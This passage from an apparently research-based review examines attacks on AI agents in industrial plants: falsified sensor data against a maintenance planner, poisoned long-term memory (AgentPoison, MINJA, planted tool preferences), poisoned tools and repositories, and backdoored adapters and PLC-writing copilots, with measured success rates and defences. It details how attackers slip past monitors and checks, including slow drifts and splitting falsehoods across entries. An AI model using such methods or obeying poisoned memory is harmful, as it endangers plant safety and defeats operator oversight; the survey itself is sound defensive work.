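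Setting the tolerance on complete engine histories solved the problem. The version with 30 predictions then referred 2.7% of windows. The method has a mathematical guarantee for the average engine, but a 5% target requires records from at least 19 comparable machines, so a plant with three identical pumps couldn't calibrate the tolerance this way.

Other defences worked well until the attacker adapted to them. The table shows how often a sensor attack made a healthy engine appear to need immediate maintenance. The last column gives the rate when the attacker knows the defence and recalculates the false data to get past it.

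| Defence (simulated engines, no language model) | Fixed pattern | Attacker adapts to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | Not applicable |
| Predictor trained on falsified examples | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Statistical detector of unusual sensor data | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Refusal when the predictor is too uncertain | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| History-based check of predicted life | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The statistical detector stopped the fixed pattern completely, but an adaptive attacker shifted the predicted life by a median of 54.1 cycles without triggering the detector. This is possible because the detector's score measures how unusual the sensor data look, and data can look normal while producing a very different prediction. The history-based check limits the predicted life directly, so the attacker can't move it far in one step. These results are for a single falsified window, and an attacker who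 can falsify several in a row does much better.

### Comparing the decision with a rule

The second check runs after the planner. It applies the fixed rule to the interval and rejects the work order if the planner chose a different urgency. The planner then gets one more attempt, with a restricted set of actions. If that also fails, the case goes to a person. In the forged-bulletin example, the rule gives "inspect" and the work order gives "maintain now", so the check rejects the order.

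The two checks protect against different attacks. The predictor reads only sensor data, so a forged manual page can't change the interval. The rule still gives the right answer, and the second check can correct the planner. Falsified sensor data change the interval, so the rule gives the wrong answer and only the first check can help.

| Protection (simulated engines, Qwen3-14B) | Text attack on urgency | Text attack on other fields | Sensor attack | Combined attack | Referred to a person without an attack |
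|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompt only | 29% | 18% | 54% | 67% | No such option |
| Provenance monitor | 29% | 0% | 54% | 67% | 0% |
| Check of predicted life only | 26% | 16% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Check of decision only | 0% | 18% | 88% | 88% | 0% |
| Both checks | 0% | 16% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Both checks and provenance monitor | 0% | 0% | 12% | 12% | 8% |

Every row includes the defensive prompt. With the decision check alone, the sensor attack succeeded in 88% of trials, far more often than with no check. The falsified interval called for immediate maintenance in every query, but in 102 of the 300 queries the planner chose an inspection instead, which happened to be harmless. The decision check rejected these work orders because they broke the rule. It then returned the urgency required for the false interval, and the planner used it.

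The check had no information that the planner lacked. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated power grid, where a physics check that relied on the same falsified readings as the agent approved 95% of unsafe requests. In the maintenance experiment, the shared data even led the check to replace the planner's safe answers with harmful ones.

The same effect explains why both checks together allowed 12% of sensor attacks, while the check of predicted life alone allowed 8%. Some falsified predictions stayed within the tolerance. When the planner responded to one of these with an inspection, the decision check made the planner order maintenance instead.

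Removing the second attempt would have brought the figure back to 8%, but the system would also have referred 46% of ordinary decisions to a person, because Qwen3-14B often failed to follow the rule even without an attack. With the second attempt, the system referred 8% of them, and all 951 rejected work orders in the study came back with the urgency that the rule required. A plant would have to choose between more work for its staff and slightly more exposure to falsified sensors.

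### What the zero means

Unlike the 12% for sensor attacks, the 0% for text attacks on urgency was guaranteed unless the software had a fault, such as failing to read a badly formatted work order. Arunkumar and colleagues define a successful text attack as one that makes the urgency differ from the rule, and the check rejects every work order in which it does. They acknowledge this and treat the zero as a test of their software, which showed no such fault in 300 attacked queries.

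*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) similarly reports that, in a simulated power grid, none of 421 unsafe commands passed a check that used the same grid model as the scoring. Such a guarantee depends on the quality of the check's rule and data. When the power lines' actual capacity was 20% lower than the model assumed, the check accepted 30.1% of unsafe commands.

Forged manual pages cannot change the maintenance urgency because the rule decides it. This result is true by construction, but it is still useful to a plant. The rule overrides the language model whenever the two differ, so the plant doesn't need the model to set the urgency. Arunkumar and colleagues reply that the planner still has to find the right procedure, choose parts and a technician, and write a justification.

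The decision check does not protect the part number, certification or time slot. Attacks on these fields succeeded in 16% of trials with both checks, compared with 18% with the defensive prompt alone. Adding the provenance monitor reduced this to 0%, but the system then referred 24% of these queries to a person. The provenance monitor and the physical checks each stop attacks that the other misses.

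The researchers chose to protect the urgency field because they expect errors there to cost the most. They put the cost of a missed engine failure at $50,000 and that of an unnecessary maintenance job at $200. They estimate that an error in another field would cost between $100 and $2,000 and could be corrected at the next visit. This seems reasonable for a wrong time slot but less convincing for a wrong part, which a technician might fit without noticing and which might then fail in service.

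### Slow attacks and forced alarms

The check of predicted life compares each prediction with those it has already accepted. An attacker can exploit this by lowering the predicted life in small steps. Each step stays within the tolerance, so the check accepts it and starts the next comparison from a lower value. The researchers estimate that lowering a healthy engine's prediction from 125 cycles to the point of a false alarm takes at least 3.4 steps, so four falsified windows could be enough.

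An attacker who did this from the start of an engine's decline caused a false alarm in 63.8% of healthy windows. The check caught the fixed pattern in time on every engine, but it didn't stop the agent before this attacker's first harmful work order on any of the attacked engines. The 63.8% is an upper limit, because the simulated attacker knew all the thresholds, recalculated the false data for every window and could produce any prediction that the allowed changes made possible. A real attacker would probably have less control.

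Making the check stricter helps only a little. For the version with a history of five predictions, a stricter tolerance reduced the slow attack's success rate in healthy windows from 86.8% to 77.5%, but raised the average cost of referring cases to staff from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision. Updating the comparison values only at an inspection every 25 cycles worked better, reducing the rate for the main version from 63.8% to 48.0%. With an inspection every 50 cycles, the rate rose to 65.5% because the old values no longer matched the engine well. The researchers conclude that a full solution would need a reference that the attacker can't alter.

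Hiding a failing engine would be more dangerous than raising a false alarm. A patient attacker hid the failure in 22.1% of windows from failing engines, and the rate was the same with any version of the check or with none. The predictor itself limited the attack, because it was much harder to push away from failure than towards it. The attacker could typically lower a prediction by 67.0 cycles but raise it by only 8.8. Another predictor might be easier to push away from failure.

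The decision check can make a hidden failure more expensive. When the falsified life of a failing engine was just within the tolerance, the planner tended to order an inspection, but the check made it choose no action. This happened in 2.5% of attacked queries, but each missed failure costs $50,000, so the average cost per decision was $840, compared with $174 for the check of predicted life alone.

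An attacker may also want to stop the agent from working. When the researchers made the predictions as implausible as possible, the system referred 96.1% of queries to a person. It issued no wrong work orders, but the maintenance staff would have had to make almost every decision themselves. They would at least know that something was wrong. ConfGuard does not protect against this attack, and the researchers suggest limiting how many cases each machine can refer and watching for a sudden rise in referrals across the plant.

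Under less extreme conditions, the checks save money at the study's prices. With no attack, using both checks cost $6.90 per decision on average, including $45 for each case that a person had to review. Under the combined attack, the average cost was $55 with both checks and $587 with the defensive prompt alone. The checks take about a tenth of a millisecond, while the planner typically takes 23 seconds, so they cause no noticeable delay.

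### From simulated engines to a real plant

All the experiments with a language model used simulated engines of a single type, with one operating condition and one kind of fault. The researchers repeated the sensor tests on a harder set of simulated engines with six operating conditions and two kinds of fault. An attacker with one falsified window could hide the problem in 9.9% of windows from failing engines in this set, compared with 0% in the simpler set. The more varied conditions made the predictions noisier, so the check needed a wider tolerance.

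The only real industrial data came from MetroPT-3, a set of recordings from a compressed-air unit on the Porto metro. This test used no language model. The history-based check reduced possible false alarms from 99.8% to 10.4% of healthy windows, and hidden failures from 50.0% to 18.3% of windows close to a failure. It also referred 7.5% of normal windows to a person, more than the 5% target. The recordings contain only two failures of one unit, far short of the 19 histories needed for the guarantee. The unit needs maintenance when it has two days left, but the tolerance was 2.5 days, so an attacker could hide the entire final warning period without exceeding the tolerance.

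These results suggest that the check can work on real equipment, but that a plant would have to adapt it to each machine. The check also needs a quantity that changes in a predictable direction. Remaining life only falls, but a furnace temperature can rise or fall by 25 °C in normal operation, so the same rule wouldn't detect the falsified thermometer. The researchers also exclude predictors that only classify a machine as likely or unlikely to fail, because every probability between 0 and 1 is physically possible.

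The researchers tested small open language models: Qwen3-14B and four others with 8 to 14 billion parameters. All five failed to follow the three-line rule in 41% to 65% of unattacked queries, and nearly all the errors were unnecessary inspections. With the defensive prompt alone, text attacks on urgency succeeded in 1% to 31% of trials, depending on the model. The planted passages came from templates, not from real compromised manuals, and the study included no commercial model hosted by its developer.

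The leading commercial models would probably resist more of the planted passages, because they have become much better at resisting hidden instructions. They might not do better against falsified sensor readings. Qwen3-14B avoided some of the harm by failing to follow the rule, and a more capable model that applied the rule correctly to a false interval would order the unnecessary maintenance every time.

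## Poisoned memory and records shared between agents

A falsified sensor reading usually stops misleading an agent once the sensor is accurate again, but the error can last much longer if the agent has stored a conclusion based on the reading in its long-term memory. This memory holds information from earlier tasks for use in later ones. Engineers and suppliers write most of a plant's knowledge base, but an agent usually writes its own memory, so an attacker who influences one task may influence many later ones.

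### What an agent stores and when it reads it

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of long-term memory. Factual memory contains statements about users or their surroundings, such as which supplier a plant prefers. Experience memory contains records of past tasks, including what the agent did and the result. Procedural memory contains steps that the agent can load and follow when a similar task comes up.

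An agent can add an entry to its memory in four ways. It may follow an instruction to remember something in a text it reads. It may have standing instructions to save whatever seems useful. It may store a summary of what happened when its context fills up or a session ends. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. The model chooses what to keep unless a text specifies the entry, and typically no program checks the entry before it is stored.

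When a new task arrives, most agents search their memory for similar entries, as they would a knowledge base, and add the closest matches to the context. Others load their memory at the start of every session. A retrieved entry can act as a precedent, where the model follows the way the agent handled a similar task. It can also act as a rule, such as a preference for one tool over another.

Memory can delay the effect of an attack until long after the poisoned text arrives. Suppose a contractor's note on Monday leads an agent to store the conclusion that a loose bracket causes the vibration alarm on a pump. Three weeks later, an operator on another shift asks about the alarm, and the agent retrieves that conclusion. The operator has never seen the note, and the day's inputs contain nothing suspicious. A filter on incoming text could have caught the attack only on that Monday, when the note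 had not yet done any harm.

### AgentPoison: planted precedents

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) introduced AgentPoison, an early attack of this kind. Without altering the model, the attacker adds a few false precedents to an agent's memory or knowledge base and chooses a short piece of text as a trigger. When a request contains the trigger, the agent retrieves the planted entries. For other requests, it retrieves genuine entries and works normally.

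The team planted 20 entries among about 23,000 in the memory of a driving agent, 4 among 10,000 passages used by a question-answering agent, and 2 among 700 in the memory of a healthcare agent. The agents used GPT-3.5 or versions of Llama 3, which are now old. On average, the search returned only planted entries in 81.2% of trials, and 62.6% of trials ended in the harm the attacker wanted, such as a collision. The paper's summary gives an average attack success rate of over 80%, which matches the retrieval figure, not the rate of harm.

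Even the 62.6% may include some ordinary errors. In one test of the healthcare agent with Llama 3, the search always returned planted entries. The agent chose the attacker's action in only 21.5% of cases, yet the rate of final harm was 65.6%. The main results give no harm rate for unattacked agents, so it is unclear how much of the harm the attack caused.

AgentPoison also requires an attacker who can write to the memory and get the trigger into someone else's request. In a plant, that would probably take an insider or a compromised memory service.

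### MINJA: poisoning through ordinary questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed both requirements in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Their attack, MINJA, requires only an account on an agent that stores all its users' tasks in a shared memory.

In the healthcare version, the attacker asks about a particular patient and adds a false explanation for why the agent should consult another patient's data instead. The agent repeats this explanation in its own reasoning, then stores the question and the reasoning together. The attacker asks more questions, each with less of the false explanation, and the agent fills in the rest from its stored records. The memory ends up with ordinary-looking questions followed by false reasoning that the agent wrote. When a doctor later asks about the patient, the agent retrieves these records as precedents and looks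 up the wrong person.

In the table, injection success is the share of the attacker's questions that led the agent to produce the false reasoning. Attack success is the share of the victim's later questions that led to the same false reasoning.

| Agent and model | What the attacker swapped | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, GPT-4 | Patient | 95.6% | 57.0% |
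| Health records, GPT-4 | Medicine | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, GPT-4 | Product | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | Product | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions, GPT-4 | Answer | 100% | 68.9% |
| Exam questions, GPT-4o | Answer | 100% | 68.9% |

The average success rates are 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for the attack. The shopping agent stored only tasks that had satisfied the user, but this gave no protection because the attacker was the user. A plant that stores a repair as successful when the technician closes the job would have the same weakness.

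At the start, the healthcare agent's memory held four records and the other agents' memories were empty. While the attacker was submitting questions, other users asked only 30 or 50, none of them about the attacker's target.

### What happens when the memory is already full

In a memory that has been in use for some time, a false record competes with genuine ones. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the patient attack with only six genuine records already stored, two of them about the targeted patient.

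| Model (health records) | Attack success, empty memory | Attack success, six genuine records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.94% | 0% |

With Llama, the agent still accepted almost every injection but followed the correct examples when it answered. The attack's success rate recovered somewhat when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, reaching 38% with GPT-4o mini and 27% with Llama. Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be much harder to poison.

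The study is small, with one pair of patients, one question and 50 variants of the attack. It also compared texts by how many characters differ, which favours genuine questions that mention only the targeted patient, whereas most of the other agents here search by meaning. But Dong and colleagues found a similar effect in one of their tests. As they increased the number of unrelated questions from 25 to 100, the patient attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The medicine attack's rate fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and the shopping attack's hardly changed.

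MINJA's average of 76.8% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to a memory that already holds many genuine records, although such records don't protect every kind of task. In a plant, they would probably protect machines with a long history best. A newly installed pump would have few genuine records to compete with a false one.

### Stored preferences that change the agent's tools

Genuine records offer less protection when the planted entry is a rule. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted "preferences" about which tools an agent should use and in what order. They call this a memory control-flow attack. The attacker only has to interact with the agent in ordinary ways, and the agent then stores the preference.

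The team tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 36 tools from each of two widely used collections. Each tool had a safe and a risky version, and the agent's instructions favoured the safe one. After storing the planted preference, the team cleared the conversation so that only memory could carry it into the next task. The agents then chose the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of trials. When the planted preference was about order, they broke a required sequence in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials. Without a planted preference, they never chose the risky tool or broke the sequence.

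With 100 harmless entries added, the tool attack's success rate was still between 91.7% and 100%. This is probably because genuine records about a patient contradict a false one, whereas a general preference can apply to every task without contradicting anything in memory.

Memory exists partly so that agents can follow stored preferences, which makes these rates less surprising. In the main test, the agents were also told to put stored preferences ahead of default guidelines. However, success rates were still at least 94.4% without those instructions, and the risky tools were labeled as harmful.

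Summarising each conversation before storing it reduced the share of preferences that reached memory to between 61% and 64%, but the ones that were stored worked every time. Even after being corrected in conversation, the agent went back to the risky tool in later tasks in every trial. An operator who corrects an agent may therefore see it do the current task properly but repeat the mistake later.

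### Tests with newer models and busier memories

Three studies from mid-2026 come closer to normal use, though all concern office work or general assistants.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested five agent designs running on four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They filled the agents' memories with a simulated week of emails, meetings and changed deadlines, then sent poisoned emails and calendar invitations. The attacker had no access to the agent and could not influence what the user asked later.

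*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases. Some of the attacks split a falsehood across several memory entries that each look harmless, and others used an entry that matters only in a particular situation, such as preparing a monthly report.

Dash and colleagues tested two complete agents, OpenClaw (the open-source assistant with the log flaw) and HERMES. Both ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model.

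| Study | Poison reached memory | Effect on later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Torres and colleagues, office assistants | About 98% | About 60% average activation |
| Gao and colleagues, general assistants | Not part of this score | 55–67% of cases, depending on the model |
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | 34% | 17% of stored entries |
| Dash and colleagues, HERMES | 67% | 65% of stored entries |

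Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the poison reaches memory, so their headline rates overstate the harm. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both agents ran on the same model, so the difference comes from how they use memory. HERMES saves content more readily and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search it.

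In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 had the highest rate, at 67%, and the older GPT-4o the lowest, at 55%, so a more capable model was not necessarily safer. Among the designs Torres and colleagues tested, the one that stores past plans as examples instead of facts acted on poison least often, in 28% to 63% of trials. But it followed a standard prompt injection in 92% of trials, while most of the others almost never did.

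These results count against part of the sceptical case, because a week of genuine memories didn't stop attacks aimed at a task the user was likely to request. But a week is short compared with years of plant records, and none of the three studies tested the strongest models now available.

### What this could look like in a factory

None of these experiments used a factory agent's memory. The examples below are invented, but all four kinds of record would be useful for a plant agent to remember.

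| Record | Constructed poisoned entry | Possible effect | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift handover | The night shift changed a filter, so low cooling flow is normal today | The agent dismisses a real loss of cooling | The next shift's handover |
| Lesson learned | Vibration alarms in the first hour after a restart are always harmless | The agent ignores such alarms on every pump | Possibly nothing until a pump fails |
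| Tuned parameter | Trials showed that the new coating bakes best at 225 °C | The agent requests the wrong setpoint | Records of good batches at 200 °C |
| Past fault diagnosis | A loose cable caused the last three bearing alarms on this pump | The agent postpones an inspection | Genuine inspection reports for the same pump |

The false diagnosis and the false parameter resemble MINJA's false precedents, so a long record of correct work could outweigh them. The false lesson is closer to the preferences in Xu and colleagues' paper. It applies to many machines, so even a hundred correct entries about individual pumps might not contradict it. A plant with limited time to check memory should probably check its general lessons first.

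Dash and colleagues tested false precedents by planting invented records of successful past tasks. OpenClaw stored the records in 32% of cases and HERMES in 73%. The stored records influenced OpenClaw's later behaviour in 12% of cases and HERMES's in 35%. Only HERMES supports writing procedures from a task, and procedures written from a poisoned task influenced its behaviour more often, in 62% of cases.

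Dash and colleagues warn that an agent that refines its own procedures may treat every run without an error as confirmation of the whole procedure, including a step an attacker added. For example, a changeover procedure that leaves out a flushing step could run many times without an error message before anyone noticed contaminated product. The check on predicted engine life had a related weakness, since an attacker could shift the accepted history a little at a time.

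### How a false conclusion spreads between agents

A plant may divide its work among several agents that read one another's conclusions. Suppose a diagnosis agent reads a forged note and concludes that a bearing alarm is a cable fault. A planning agent reads that conclusion and cancels the inspection. A reporting agent then tells the manager that the diagnosis and planning agents agree that the pump is healthy, although both relied on the same forged note.

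The forged wording may have disappeared after the first step. The planning agent received a short, well-formed message from another of the plant's own agents, and a filter would have little reason to reject it.

Probability theory shows why the agreement adds nothing. Suppose 10% of alarms like this one come from cable faults, so the odds are 1 to 9. An inspector reports a cable fault in 90% of cases where there is one and in 10% of cases where there isn't. Such a report is nine times as likely if the fault is real, so it multiplies the odds by 9:

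odds after n independent reports = (1/9) × 9ⁿ

One report raises the probability from 10% to 50%. Three independent reports raise the odds to 81 to 1, or about 99%. If three agents repeat one inspector's report, that is still one piece of evidence, and the probability stays at 50%. If an attacker wrote the report and would have done so whatever the cause, it is not evidence, and the probability stays at 10%, but a manager who treated the three agents as independent would put it at 99%.

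A plant should therefore count the sources behind a conclusion rather than the agents that agree with it. A second agent adds evidence if it uses something the first didn't, such as a technician's handheld vibration measurement. An agent doesn't add evidence by rereading its own stored conclusion, however many times it has stored it.

Few studies have measured this kind of spread. Gao and colleagues include messages from other agents among their three ways of poisoning memory, but in each case they test only the later behaviour of the agent whose memory was poisoned, so their results cover one handover rather than a chain of agents. Hu and colleagues found that discussion raised a team's error rate, but their debate experiment took place outside industry. How far a false diagnosis would spread through a real plant's agents can only be inferred.

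### Finding and removing a poisoned entry

The best time to block a poisoned entry is before the agent stores it, but existing filters do this poorly. When Torres and colleagues asked a ChatGPT model to look for prompt injection in their messages, it detected 85% of the injections phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as facts or polite requests. Dong and colleagues wrote a detection prompt specifically for the healthcare attack. It caught 131 of 135 malicious questions about patients but none in the shopping tests. A more general prompt worked in more settings, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless patient questions.

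Torres and colleagues did better with a checklist that scores each candidate entry on criteria such as its source, whether it contradicts other memories and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. The checklist reduced the share of poisoned entries that reached memory to an average of 15% with three of the four models, but only to 77% with the small Llama model. A second check at retrieval brought overall attack success below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama, with little loss of usefulness. The attackers didn't know about the checks, so these rates could be higher against attackers who did.

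Gao and colleagues found that checks on single entries stopped many direct attacks but often missed falsehoods split between entries, as well as entries that become harmful only in a later situation. Such entries may have nothing wrong with them that a filter could detect when the agent stores them.

Dash and colleagues propose recording where each entry came from so that an agent can discount or ignore entries from untrusted sources, but they haven't tested this. The record would need to include everything the agent had read when it wrote the entry. In MINJA, the agent itself wrote the false reasoning, so a record that named only the writer would make the entry look trustworthy.

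A trust score is a poor substitute for such a record. Sunil and colleagues had a model score each entry before the system stored it. With GPT-4o mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, which kept out malicious ones but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it gave 82 entries a perfect score and accepted them, though 54 were malicious.

**Expiry.** Memory entries can lose weight with age or disappear after a set time. This works well for shift handovers, which are of little use after a few days, but poorly for lessons learned, because a lesson about a rare fault may be valuable years later. Dong and colleagues also point out that an attacker can poison the memory just before the victim uses it, when the entry is still new.

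**Quarantine.** A plant could hold new entries from outside sources until someone confirms them. It could also withdraw suspicious entries without deleting them, so that the agent stops using them but investigators can still examine them. A related measure is to separate rules from preferences. Xu and colleagues stored the developers' rules separately and told the agent that they took priority. In one tool collection, this reduced the attack's success rate to 8.3% for GPT-5 mini and 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in the other collection the rate was still 58.3% for Claude and 100% for Gemini.

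**Rollback.** Restoring a copy of the memory from before the poisoning removes the poisoned entry and everything the agent derived from it. Torres and colleagues restored a copy they knew to be clean before each attack scenario. A plant would first have to find out when the memory was poisoned, and would lose every genuine lesson stored since then. It would also have to restore the memories of other agents that had received the false conclusion, or they might pass it back to the first agent.

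None of these measures reverses decisions the agent has already made. To find the decisions a poisoned entry may have affected, investigators need a log of which entries the agent retrieved for each decision. They can then list the work orders, setpoints and messages that followed from the poisoned entry, along with any new entries the agent wrote during those tasks, and repeat the search for each new entry. Some of the decisions they find will have been correct despite the poisoned entry.

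Gao and colleagues' method for analysing attacks could help to narrow the list. They run a task again without one of the retrieved entries and measure how much the response changes:

influence of entry i = d(r, r₋ᵢ)

Here r is the original response, r₋ᵢ is the response without entry i, and d measures the difference between them. If removing the false cable diagnosis changes the response from "postpone" to "inspect", the entry probably caused the decision. Because a model's responses can vary, investigators would need to repeat the test several times.

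Testing entries by removing them one at a time can miss copies. If the agent has stored the false diagnosis twice, removing either copy may not change the decision, so both would appear harmless. Gao and colleagues also remove entries in pairs, which would reveal two copies but might not reveal three or more. Investigators should therefore remove all entries with the same origin together, which again requires a record of that origin.

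The clean-up can also introduce errors. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that learns a new policy from each attack it observes. An attacker can exploit this by launching a real attack that leads the defence to adopt a policy that blocks the attack but also causes a lasting loss of service. In a plant, an agent misled by a forged supplier bulletin might store a rule to ignore supplier bulletins, and then miss a real recall.

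## Poisoned tools, code and trained models

Poison can also come with an agent's own software, and cleaning the agent's memory doesn't remove it. Plants often hire an integrator, a company that assembles a system from parts made by others. The integrator may install tools from a public directory, let a coding agent work on shared code, or download a model someone else trained. An attacker who poisons one of these components doesn't need access to the plant's documents, logs or sensors.

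A poisoned tool can mislead the agent through its description or its output. A poisoned repository (a shared collection of source code) can harm an agent that runs or copies its code. A poisoned model or adapter (a small add-on set of trained weights) can carry a backdoor that stays dormant until its trigger appears. Only one of the experiments below involved industrial control, and it tested the writing of PLC programs.

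### Tools that mislead the agent

A model chooses a tool largely by its name and description, as in the simulated factory of Köhle and colleagues, so whoever writes the description can influence which tool the agent calls. Whoever writes the tool's code controls what it returns.

*FuncPoison* (Long and Li, 2025) tested this on two systems for self-driving cars, using scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. In one of them, AgentDriver, a perception agent calls functions from a shared library to find nearby objects and predict their movements. Other agents handle memory and reasoning, and a planning agent produces the car's path. The simulated attacker could add functions to the library or edit their descriptions, but couldn't change the models or their instructions.

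The perception agent called a function with an ordinary description in 18.3% of cases. A misleading claim in the description raised this to 34.5%, and a description that exploited the model's bias toward familiar formats raised it to 98%. The poisoned function then returned false information, such as a report that the road was clear. An attack succeeded if the planned path hit something or strayed too far from the path a human driver had taken.

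| Driving agents, recorded scenes | No attack | Poisoned function |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDriver, collision or over 3 metres off | 15.5% | 86.3% |
| AgentDriver, collision or over 6 metres off | 2.5% | 82.3% |
| AgentThink, collision or over 3 metres off | 16.3% | 84.2% |
| AgentThink, collision or over 6 metres off | 2.4% | 79.5% |

The 6-metre results are more informative, because the systems rarely strayed that far without an attack. Most successful attacks caused wrong paths rather than crashes, since AgentDriver's collision rate rose only from 0.25% to 4.58%. The agents tested were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now old. Long and Li tried eight defences, and none brought the attack's 3-metre success rate below 78.7%. Many of these defences guard against text from outside the system, but the poisoned description came from the system's own library.

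The experiment also measured how an error spreads along a chain of agents. When the false output passed through the memory and reasoning agents before reaching the planner, about 30% to 40% of attacks still counted as successful at the 20-metre limit, so the later agents evidently didn't correct the error.

A tool's code can also do harm without misleading the agent. It usually runs with the agent's access to files, which may include passwords, the knowledge base and the agent's memory. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, had language models write 1,300 malicious tools that did 13 kinds of harm, such as deleting an agent's records or adding false ones. Each tool cost 1 to 4 cents to write with leading commercial models. The researchers then hid this code in 5,727 real tools from public directories. They ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and all of them did both their advertised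 job and the hidden harm.

Scanners gave an integrator little help. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, missed at least 98% of the altered tools for every kind of harm. When Hu, Jia and colleagues counted an alarm from any of their scanners as a detection, they missed between 0.5% and 21.5% of the altered tools, depending on the harm, but flagged between 51% and 82% of harmless repositories, depending on their purpose. An integrator who got that many false alarms would probably start to ignore them. The study tested the tools' code and the scanners, so it doesn't show how often an agent would choose such a tool or change a decision because of it.

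### Repositories that harm coding agents

A coding agent reads a repository, edits its files and runs its programs. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that poisons repositories automatically. The system identifies which code an agent will run during a normal task, hides malicious code where a reviewer is unlikely to look, and changes how it is hidden each time the agent detects it. An attacker could do all this in advance on their own copy of a commercial agent.

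The system succeeded in 71.6% of its attempts to poison a repository, typically after five to eight trials. Yang and colleagues collected 384 successfully poisoned repositories and tested them on agents other than those used to refine them.

| What the hidden code did (ordinary software) | Success against the agent used for refinement | Success when reused on other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sent data to an outsider | 56% | 59% |
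| Deleted files | 55% | 63% |
| Replaced security-sensitive values | 79% | 44% |
| Left a hidden way into the software | 96% | 36% |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of coding product. Changing the model moved the average success rate by 22 to 31 points, while changing the product moved it by 9.1 points at most. Claude Opus 5 triggered the hidden code in 25.5% of the repositories when running in Anthropic's coding product, compared with 63.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's.

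The result for Opus 5 is far worse than the 2.0% that attackers achieved with hidden instructions in Anthropic's benchmark. The two tests aren't directly comparable, particularly because every repository in this one had already succeeded against some agent. Another plausible reason for the difference is that hidden instructions have to get the model to do something new, whereas poisoned code only has to run as part of a task the user requested.

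None of the six types of task involved machine control, and the agents ran the hidden code rather than copying it into a new program. The results are therefore better evidence of the risk to an automation engineer's computer than of the risk to a PLC.

### A robot with a poisoned adapter

A plant that wants a model to use its own command format can train an adapter instead of the whole model. A common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A:

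new weights = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds almost 17 million numbers. With B only 16 columns wide and A only 16 rows high, the adapter has about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Adapters therefore take little compute to train and are easy to share, but an integrator can't tell what one does by reading its numbers. A poisoned model can also look genuine. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, mentions PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a model that gave false information appeared on a public site and looked just like the real one.

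*From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, April 2026) tested poisoned adapters on a robot controlled through ROS 2, a common type of robot software. A user types an instruction, and a language model turns it into a structured command with fixed fields for forward speed, turning speed and duration. Another program converts the command into motion. This program can read any correctly formatted command, even if it doesn't match the user's instruction.

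The researchers trained each adapter on about 500 normal examples and 300 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples paired a particular phrase in the instruction with a left turn, whatever the user had asked for. The attacker controlled only the training, so the attack depended on someone later typing the phrase, an everyday one that a user could type innocently.

The attack's effect on the robot depended heavily on whether the poisoned examples contained plain-language plans or structured commands. With poisoned plans, the trigger made the model write the wrong plan, but when the software then prompted it for a structured command, the model generally followed the user's original instruction, so the robot moved correctly. With poisoned commands, the robot made the turn the attacker had chosen. A backdoor in the plan could still be dangerous in an agent that derives its commands from the plan alone.

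| Robot simulation and small robot car, poisoned commands | No defence | Second model checks each command |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | About 83% | About 20% |
| Normal instructions carried out correctly | Over 93% | Similar |
| Time from instruction to motion | Under 1 second | 8–9 seconds |

The test covered four openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Without poisoning, the robot carried out almost 100% of normal instructions correctly, so the adapter caused a small loss of accuracy that an integrator might attribute to imperfect training. Xie and Wei-Kocsis give averages rather than separate results for the simulation and the car, and don't say how many trials they ran.

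The defence used another language model, without the poisoned adapter, to check whether each command matched the user's instruction. This check works well for a robot told to move forward, because the instruction determines the right command. It would work less well for the furnace agent, whose user asks for the supplier's current temperature without giving a number. The delay it adds is serious for a moving robot but would matter little to a maintenance planner that already takes 23 seconds per decision.

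### Agents that write PLC programs

Automation engineers can already buy assistants that write PLC programs, such as Siemens's Industrial Copilots. An, Xiaoxia and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor in this kind of model in *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots*. They designed six types of malicious control logic and fine-tuned several models on requests paired with malicious programs. When a request contained the trigger, the models wrote malicious code 82.92% of the time on average. The code was over 95% similar in meaning to harmless code and passed the quality checks.

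A control program can be very similar to the correct version and still be unsafe. For example, raising the temperature at which a furnace program shuts down the heating from 230 °C to 250 °C would leave almost everything else in the program the same.

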